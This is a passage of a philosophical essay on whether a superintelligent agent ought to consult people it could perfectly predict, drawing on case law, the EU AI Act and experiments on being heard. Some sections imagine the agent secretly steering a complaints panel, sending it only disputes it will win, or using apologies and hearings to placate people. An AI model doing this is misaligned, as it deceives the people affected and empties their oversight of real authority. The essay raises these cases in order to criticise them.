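| Ask only the 50 people it is least sure about, if they include all 10 | 0 | 50 |

Let *w* be the harm of being stuck with a wrong settlement and *d* the harm of waiting a month. Settling at once does 10*w* of harm and asking everyone does 1,000*d*, so asking everyone is better only if *w* is more than 100 times *d*. A wrong settlement would have to be worse than waiting more than eight years for the right one. That might be true if the agent demolished a house that its owner wanted to repair, but not if it sent somebody the wrong tractor.

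Correcting mistakes afterwards looks much better than asking everyone, because it means 20 months of waiting instead of 1,000, but it works only if the ten people notice the mistakes and complain. If they have lived under the agent for fifty years and think only cranks complain, some mistakes will become permanent. An agent that relies on complaints to correct its errors therefore has a practical reason to keep people in the habit of complaining.

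The totals also count every month of waiting as equally bad, though a month in a tent is much worse than a month without a garden shed. The agent could give everyone shelter and living expenses immediately, then ask what they wanted as a final settlement. They would still wait a month for the settlement, but most would suffer much less in the meantime.

### When the forecasts are never wrong

Now suppose the agent forecasts all 1,000 choices correctly. Asking everyone still adds 1,000 months of waiting, but it no longer prevents any mistakes. If asking were only a way to find out what people want, the agent should stop asking.

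The Howard-Snyders give an example of a request that matters even though it conveys no information. You are working at home when you see your neighbour outside with a suitcase, anxiously checking his watch. His lift is obviously late. You have just as much reason to carry on working as to drive him, so you carry on. Then he rings the bell and asks you for a lift. The Howard-Snyders think it would now be wrong to refuse.

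This shows that a request can add a reason, but not that you should have waited to be asked before helping. The agent has a reason to wait for Nell only when the decision is hers. If it owes her exactly $500 for a broken fence, it should send the money, and she can return it if she wants to waive the debt. If it plans to rebuild her house, it should ask her first, even though it knows she will say yes, because it doesn't have her permission until she gives it.

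How long a delay this justifies depends on how much it matters that Nell decides for herself, which we can call *a*. With perfect forecasts, asking her is worthwhile if *a* is greater than *d*, the harm from the delay. Nobody can put a precise figure on *a*, but the agent can often make *d* smaller. Once Nell has somewhere comfortable to stay, a month's delay does her little harm, and even a modest interest in deciding for herself is enough to justify it. If she is trapped in a flooded cellar, the agent should get her out without waiting for an answer.

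Nell's answer can be meaningful even if the agent already knows it, because the agent could foresee that she will choose brick and still be prepared to build in timber if she chose that. The Howard-Snyders argue that words don't amount to a petition if the speaker thinks they can't affect what the hearer does. Someone who tells you that nothing he says will make any difference to you, and then asks you to pass the salt, is joking or insulting you. Nell would be in this position if the agent were going to carry out its plan whatever she said.

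Cohoe, in *How Could Prayer Make a Difference?*, describes a man whose wife asks him to bath their children, which he would have done anyway because he likes them to be clean. On Cohoe's view, he still acts on her request if he recognises that it gives him sufficient reason by itself. Cohoe contrasts him with a man who trims his tree after a neighbour asks him to, but does it for his own reasons and without caring what the neighbour wants. So the agent can honour Nell's choice even when it would have built the same house without asking her.

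### Urgent and trivial matters

Even when something is a basic good, a person may still need to agree to it, as a patient who is awake must agree to surgery. Basinger's distinction might suggest that the agent should provide important things unasked and leave people to ask for trivial ones, but the agent would then decide where Nell lived and let her choose her parking space.

Urgency is a better reason for acting before asking. If delay would do serious harm and Nell can't answer in time, the agent should act, explain itself as soon as she can listen, and let her undo whatever can still be undone. The case for asking first is strongest when the decision is important and can wait, as with where to rebuild a house.

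Trivial matters are rarely urgent, but questions about them take up people's attention. If the agent consulted Nell about every blocked drain, she would soon agree to anything to make the questions stop. But never asking her would raise Tocqueville's worry that people lose their independence in small matters. One solution is to let Nell tell the agent to deal with drains until further notice, which would be her own decision and one she could change.

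### Losing on purpose

A father playing chess with his six-year-old daughter leaves his queen where she can take it and pretends not to notice. She is delighted to win, but if she found out, she would probably feel that he had not taken her seriously. An agent that asks questions when it already knows the answers may seem to treat adults the same way.

The objection is strongest if the agent holds back only because doing so is good for people. Davison suggests that people might get the benefits of petitionary prayer from a false belief that prayers make a difference. Similarly, a superintelligence that only wanted to keep people active and confident could set up a complaints panel and secretly steer it to decisions the agent had already made. If Stump's argument is only about good effects, it gives the agent little reason not to do this, except that people might find out. Secret steering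 is plainly wrong if the argument is about respect, because it takes away the panel's authority to decide.

The father could instead remove his queen before the game and then play as well as he can. His daughter would know about the handicap, and if she won, the win would be real. The agent could be just as open with Nell by telling her that it expects her to choose brick and could have built the house by now, but is waiting because the house is hers. This might irritate her slightly, but the agent would not be pretending.

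An agent with perfect forecasts could also cheat without steering anyone, by sending the panel only disputes it knew it would win and then obeying every ruling. To prevent this, the residents should decide which kinds of dispute go to the panel. They would also have more reason to trust the arrangement if the agent had lost some cases that mattered to it and carried out the rulings anyway.

### Room as a favour

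Embry (2018), in *On (Not) Believing That God Has Answered a Prayer*, imagines a rich stranger writing to you. She will help you when circumstances allow, but only if you write to her, because she does not want to meddle in your life. Embry is answering Davison, who argues that if we can't tell which good things God gives us because we asked, we can't tell whether he is respecting our boundaries. Embry replies that what we really care about is that God is not in fact meddling and that we have no reason to think he is.

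This is less reassuring when the powerful party controls Nell's water and could meddle without leaving a trace. She would want positive evidence that it was not meddling, not just a lack of evidence that it was. Even with that evidence, she might only be receiving a favour. The benefactor reads your letters out of kindness, and if she had promised nothing, she could stop without wronging you. Job, too, got his hearing only because God chose to appear. If the agent listens to Nell in the same spirit, its listening doesn't show that it recognises her standing.

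But an agent can choose to hold back without doing anyone a favour. If a strong man walking behind you at night could take your wallet and chooses not to, you don't owe him thanks, because the wallet is yours. Nell's decisions about her house can be hers in the same way, even if the agent could easily override them.

Suppose the agent forgot to ask her and rebuilt her house exactly as she would have wanted. It would have nothing to apologise for if asking was only a favour, but if the decision was hers, it would owe her an apology even though she liked the house, just as the parents owe one in Darwall's broccoli example.

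The agent could also promise to ask, and let the panel decide whether it had kept its word. Even someone who doubted Nell's original authority would then have to accept that she had a claim. But, as Sparrow would point out, she would still depend on the agent's goodwill, because it could choose to stop holding back. To change that, the residents would need some control that the agent could not take back, such as a sluice gate that it could not open without them.

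## What law and experiments show about being heard when the outcome is settled

An agent that knows what Nell will say could decide there is no point in asking her. Human officials often reason this way about people whose cases look hopeless, and English judges have argued for more than fifty years about whether the law should allow this.

### Hearings that would make no difference

In *Glynn v Keele University* (1971), the vice-chancellor fined a student for appearing naked on campus and barred him from living there, without hearing him first. The judge thought this was unfair but granted no remedy, because the student did not dispute the facts and had lost only the chance to plead for a lighter penalty. In *Cinnamond v British Airports Authority* (1980), the authority banned six minicab drivers from Heathrow without a hearing. They had long records of touting for passengers there, and the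 Court of Appeal rejected their complaint, partly because nothing they could have said would have helped.

Mr Justice Megarry gave the best-known reply to this kind of reasoning in *John v Rees* (1970), a case about a quarrel in a local Labour Party. He wrote that anyone who works with the law has seen "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and supposedly unanswerable charges that were completely answered. He added that people feel resentment when a decision goes against them and they had no chance to influence it.

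Lord Justice Bingham returned to the question in *Regina v Chief Constable of the Thames Valley Police, Ex parte Cotton* (1990), a case about a probationary police officer. He expected that it would very rarely be fair to decide without hearing the person affected, and gave six reasons:

- If someone never had the chance to put his case, it may be hard to know what his case would have been.
- What people confidently expect often doesn't happen.
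- Decision-makers should be open to argument, so a complainant's position should not get weaker as the decision-maker's mind closes.
- A court that asks whether a hearing would have mattered may drift into judging whether the decision was right, which is not its job.
- Appearances matter.
- A person whom an official must treat fairly has a right to be heard, and courts should not lightly deny rights.

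Parliament has since given officials some protection through the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015. The High Court in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy in judicial review if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would have been much the same anyway, though it can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. The rule concerns remedies, so an official who skips a hearing may still have acted unfairly even if the claimant gets no remedy.

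In the UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013), three prisoners complained that the board had refused to hear them in person. Michael Osborn had left prison on licence in February 2009 and returned the same day, after reaching his hostel twenty minutes late. His offender manager also reported an alarming remark he had made about firearms. The board sent only 145 of the 12,388 recall cases it considered in 2009–10 to a hearing.

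The court ruled unanimously that the board had treated all three men unfairly. Lord Reed wrote that a prisoner's chance of release cannot settle whether he should have a hearing. One of the three got a hearing in 2011, and the board still refused to release him, but on Lord Reed's reasoning that does not excuse its earlier refusal to hear him. The board changed its practice after the ruling, and under the Parole Board's *Annex E Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013), a panel can no longer refuse a hearing on the ground that it would have no material effect on the outcome.

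### Why God heard Adam

Judges have defended hearings partly because officials make mistakes and partly because officials owe people respect. If the decision-maker is never wrong, only the second reason applies.

An official who skips a hearing is predicting that it would not change the outcome, and Megarry's point was that such predictions are wrong more often than the people making them expect. Bingham's first two reasons also concern error. They are strong reasons for a parole board to listen, but they would apply to a superintelligence only if its forecasts were sometimes wrong.

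Lord Reed argued that a fair procedure respects the people it affects by treating them as having a point of view. He quoted the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thought that officials should not apply a rule to a person as if dealing with "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". A person, unlike either, can explain himself. Lord Reed illustrated this with an eighteenth-century case about the scholar Richard Bentley, whom Cambridge had stripped of his degrees without a hearing. A judge in that case remarked that even God did not sentence Adam before calling on him to make his defence. God is omniscient, so hearing Adam could not have improved the decision.

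Another judge, Lord Hoffmann, had said that a hearing spares people a sense of injustice. Lord Reed preferred to start with the cause of that feeling, which is that someone has failed to respect them. The difference matters for Nell, because an agent that only had to prevent the feeling could do so with a soothing letter.

Lord Reed added the condition that the person must have something relevant to say. Nell can meet it even if the agent already knows everything she would say, because a statement can be relevant without being new. Adam's excuse was relevant to his sentence even though God knew what it would be. It would have been irrelevant only if God would have passed the same sentence however good the excuse was.

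Bingham's third reason also holds even when prediction is perfect. If certainty excused an official from listening, people would have less ground for complaint as the agent got better at forecasting.

Still, no English court has had to deal with an infallible official. The UK Supreme Court relied on accuracy and the rule of law as well as respect, and parole boards make mistakes. The judgment is good evidence that the law counts respect as a reason for a hearing, but it doesn't show how much delay or expense respect alone would justify.

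The importance of being heard probably depends on the kind of decision. Most people want an accurate cancer diagnosis and care little whether a doctor or a machine produces it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) contrasts this with criminal sentencing. He thinks a defendant sentenced by a robot judge would lose something important, even if the sentence were less biased than a human judge's, because the rule of law involves reciprocity between fellow citizens. The flooding of Mara's valley involved both kinds of decision. She had little to contribute to predicting the drought, which was like making a diagnosis, but choosing whose land to flood was more like passing sentence.

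### What Article 86 lets people demand

Vredenburgh and Lazar argued that institutions have a moral duty to explain their decisions. The European Union has now made a narrower version of this duty law, in Article 86 of its AI Act. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation if the following conditions hold:

- An organisation made a decision about her on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing.
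- The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Her demand goes to the organisation that used the system (the "deployer"), not to the system or the company that built it. EU or national law may create exceptions, and Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already gives her the same right.

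Article 86 leaves it to Mara to judge whether the effect is harmful, so an organisation could not refuse to answer simply because its forecasts showed that she was better off. But the article would probably not help her with the flood, because it excludes the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure and includes safety components used in supplying water. Even where the article applies, it gives people no right to a hearing before the decision or to compensation after it.

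It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists no later date for Article 86. But amendments made in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legislators attribute the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. An organisation could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk under Article 86 until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

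Campaigners for the right to an explanation have mainly argued that decisions can be wrong. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says people need explanations so that they can challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions. But the right as written does not require a person to show that a decision was mistaken before demanding an explanation, so it would still apply to an organisation whose AI never made mistakes.

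### Whether repair waits for the victim

Lawyers also disagree about what Mara can demand afterwards. When one person wrongfully injures another, tort law usually makes the injurer pay. Some lawyers think this is because the injurer already had a duty to repair the damage, while others think it is because the victim has the power to take legal action against the injurer and has chosen to use it.

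John Gardner defended the first view in *What Is Tort Law For? Part 1* (2011). He argued that the reason behind a duty does not vanish when someone breaches it. Suppose I ought to keep my cattle off your wheat, but they eat it. I can no longer do what I should have done, but the reason I had to protect your wheat is now a reason to do the next best thing, such as replacing it. I have that reason as soon as the wheat is gone, whether or not you complain.

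Zipursky (2003) defends the second view, civil recourse theory, in *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*. He points out that courts award many remedies that have nothing to do with making the victim whole, and sometimes refuse to impose liability for injuries that are wrongful under tort law. His most important objection is that the law imposes no unconditional duty to pay for the damage. The state does nothing until the victim sues, and if she wins, the judgment makes the injurer liable to her. A review of *Recognizing Wrongs*, Zipursky's later book with John Goldberg, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the victim's power as the power to summon the defendant to court to answer for what he did.

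Goldberg and Zipursky sometimes describe this power as a civilised form of revenge. Darwall and Darwall (2011), in *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability*, think this is a mistake. Revenge answers contempt with contempt, as in cultures of honour, where an insulted man restores his status by humiliating whoever insulted him. A person who sues, by contrast, demands respect while also respecting the defendant, because she treats him as someone who can answer and submits to the same rules herself.

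A defender of the duty of repair can explain why it is up to the victim to sue. Ripstein's *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies* (2011) argues that a person has a right to her own body and property, and that only she can decide whether to exercise it. She keeps this right when someone takes what is hers, and the remedy gives back what was taken. Darwall and Darwall object that Ripstein follows Kant in treating a right as permission to use force. If that is all a right is, the wrongdoer cannot complain when the victim recovers her property, but he does not have to answer to her for taking it.

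The two views can be partly reconciled, since Zipursky is explaining the law. A driver who dents a parked car may have a moral duty to pay for the damage at once, even if no court would make him pay until the owner sued.

### A deed that arrives before the lawsuit

Both sides can hold that the superintelligence owes repair for flooding the valley even if flooding it was right. Darwall and Darwall quote Jules Coleman, a leading defender of the duty of repair, who held that a person can suffer a wrongful loss even when the act that caused it was permissible or praiseworthy. A hiker who breaks a cabin window to get inside and survive a blizzard does nothing blameworthy, but most people think he should pay for the window.

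If Gardner is right, the agent behaved almost ideally when it sent Mara the deed before she asked. It had a duty to repair the damage as soon as the water rose, so it had no reason to wait for a complaint, just as Lena had no reason to wait for Omar to ask for his money. But it may not have done the next best thing. If it owed Mara a say in what happened to her land as well as the land itself, the nearest substitute would include a say in choosing the new orchard.

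On the civil recourse view, the flood gave Mara the power to require the agent to answer for it. Receiving the deed to the new orchard did not end that power, though accepting the orchard as full settlement would. Until she does, she can still call the agent to account, even though the orchard's value might reduce what she could win to nothing.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar situation in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016). José Gomez had sued the advertising company Campbell-Ewald over an unwanted text message recruiting for the US Navy. The company offered him all the money he could have won for himself, and when he didn't accept, it argued there was nothing left to decide. The Court ruled six to three that an unaccepted offer could not end his case. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that federal courts exist to settle real disputes and that there isn't one when the plaintiff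 can have everything he asks for.

The majority did not decide what would happen if a defendant handed over the full amount, which is closer to what the agent did. *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) is more helpful to Mara. Officials at a public college had stopped a student from handing out religious literature, and they dropped the policy after he sued. The Supreme Court let him continue his suit for nominal damages, which can be as little as one dollar, because the officials had already violated his rights. Mara could argue for a ruling on the flood for the same reason, if the flood violated one of her legal rights.

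People who accept money in place of a lawsuit often feel that they have given something up. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead, and anyone who took its money gave up the right to sue the airlines. Gillian Hadfield surveyed and interviewed people who faced this choice for *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008). Many told her that a lawsuit, unlike the fund, offered a way to find out what had happened, hear a public finding about who was responsible, and help make sure that something changed. Darwall and Darwall summarise work on the fund and on injury claims by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who likewise concluded that claimants care most about holding someone to account and receiving an apology.

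Mara's package would have met some of these wishes, since it contained an explanation and an apology. But it could not have given her a public finding, because only the agent had examined its own actions.

### An apology nobody asked for

An apology isn't generally defective just because nobody demanded it, and the best apologies are often unprompted. If a friend forgets your birthday and calls the next morning to say sorry, you will probably think better of her than if you had to complain first.

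An apology does need someone to receive it. Darwall and Darwall imagine a victim who finds her attacker's diary and reads that he is guilty and sincerely sorry. She has not found an apology, because he was not addressing her. The agent did address Mara, so if it was sincere, it could have acknowledged her authority without waiting for her to speak.

An early apology may still work less well than a later one. Cynthia Frantz and Courtney Bennigson, in *Better Late Than Early* (2005), asked people about conflicts they had been through, then asked others to imagine one in which the apology came early, late or not at all. In both studies, people were more satisfied when the apology came later, apparently because by then they felt the other person had heard and understood them. The agent apologised before Mara had said anything. It may have understood her perfectly, but she had no way of knowing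 that, and she had not had the chance to explain herself.

It could also have used the apology to keep her quiet. Jennifer Robbennolt, in *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered to settle. When the cyclist did not apologise, 52 percent were inclined to accept. When he apologised and took responsibility, 73 percent were inclined to accept the same money. When he only expressed sympathy, 35 percent were. An agent that wanted people to drop their claims would therefore have reason to send everyone a full apology immediately, whatever it thought of those claims.

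Suppose the agent wrote the apology before it opened the sluices. It could still sincerely regret what the flood did to Mara, as someone can regret breaking a promise to take a neighbour to hospital. But if it had time to write to her, it probably had time to ask her, and its apology for not asking is unconvincing if it had already decided to apologise instead.

An unasked apology can therefore acknowledge that the agent wronged Mara and has to answer to her. She decides whether to forgive it. If the agent closes the file when it sends the letter, it takes her decision for granted, even if it knows what she will decide.

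### Speaking after the decision

If people cared about being heard only because it might get them a better result, they would stop caring once the result was fixed. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task and set each a goal for how much to get done. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some not at all.

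The students who spoke before the outcome was settled thought the procedure was the fairest. But those who spoke when it was too late to change the outcome still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. A feeling of control explained only part of the difference. This is the closest experimental parallel to Nell's situation, because the students who spoke too late still seemed to gain something from speaking.

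This result could help a manipulative agent as much as a respectful one. If people feel better after speaking to someone who has already decided, a manipulative agent could hold hearings just to keep them content. The difference between speaking before the decision and speaking after it suggests that people do care about influencing the outcome. The students also had much less at stake than someone who has lost an orchard.

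### Paying to keep a decision

Other experiments have measured what people will give up to decide for themselves. The difficulty is that people may want to keep a decision because they expect to decide better than anyone else would. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz avoided this problem in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014).

1. Each player in charge could make a decision herself or hand it over to a partner. She said how hard the partner would have to work before she would hand it over.
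2. At exactly that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive to her. Each option gives her some chance of a larger payment, so each amounts to a lottery.
3. The experimenters later showed her the same two lotteries with no decision attached, and found out what sure sum of money each was worth to her.
4. If she had cared only about the money, the two sums would have been equal.

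Participants accepted worse prospects in order to stay in charge. The lotteries they would have received by handing over the decision were worth about 17 percent more on average than the ones they received by keeping it.

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found something similar with a simpler design in *The Control Premium* (2014). (This David Owens is an economist, not the philosopher who wrote about promises.) Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of who would get it right, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control.

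It is less clear what people are paying for. In *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2014), Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate three possible motives: wanting to choose, wanting power over others, and not wanting others to interfere. The wish to avoid interference explained the most. That fits Mara's objection to the orchard somebody else picked for her better than it fits the idea that people enjoy making decisions.

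None of this proves that people have standing, because people also value choices that give them no claim on anybody. Ellen Langer, in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), described a lottery in which office workers bought tickets for a dollar each. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one they were given. Those who had picked their own later asked an average of $8.67 to sell it, and the others asked $1.96, although picking a ticket did not improve the odds. A superintelligence could dismiss the other findings by saying that Nell's wish to decide about her house is the same illusion.

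Picking a lottery ticket only feels like control over the draw, whereas Nell really would be deciding whether her house was brick or timber. But her willingness to pay to keep that decision cannot be what makes it hers, because a rich neighbour might pay more to make it for her, and it still would not be his. Likewise, a person so worn down that she no longer cared about being heard would still have a right to a hearing.

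### Hearings before a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which participants read about legal proceedings and rated how fair they were. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing, and also when people could understand its decisions. The paper suggests that such improvements might even close the gap.

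Participants in this study had to imagine the machine, years before anyone could use the AI systems of 2026, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The effect of the hearing is more relevant here, because it suggests that people can value a chance to speak even when only a machine is listening, without sharing Tasioulas's view that a fair judge has to be a fellow citizen.

But we can't tell from these ratings whether people were thinking about error or respect. A participant might have wanted a hearing because the AI could otherwise miss something. The same doubt partly applies to Lind's students, who may have hoped the experimenter would listen next time. No one in any of these experiments faced a judge or partner that already knew exactly what they would say. To test the argument from respect, researchers would have to seal an accurate prediction of each person's words in an envelope,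 convince her that it was accurate, and see whether she still wanted to speak.
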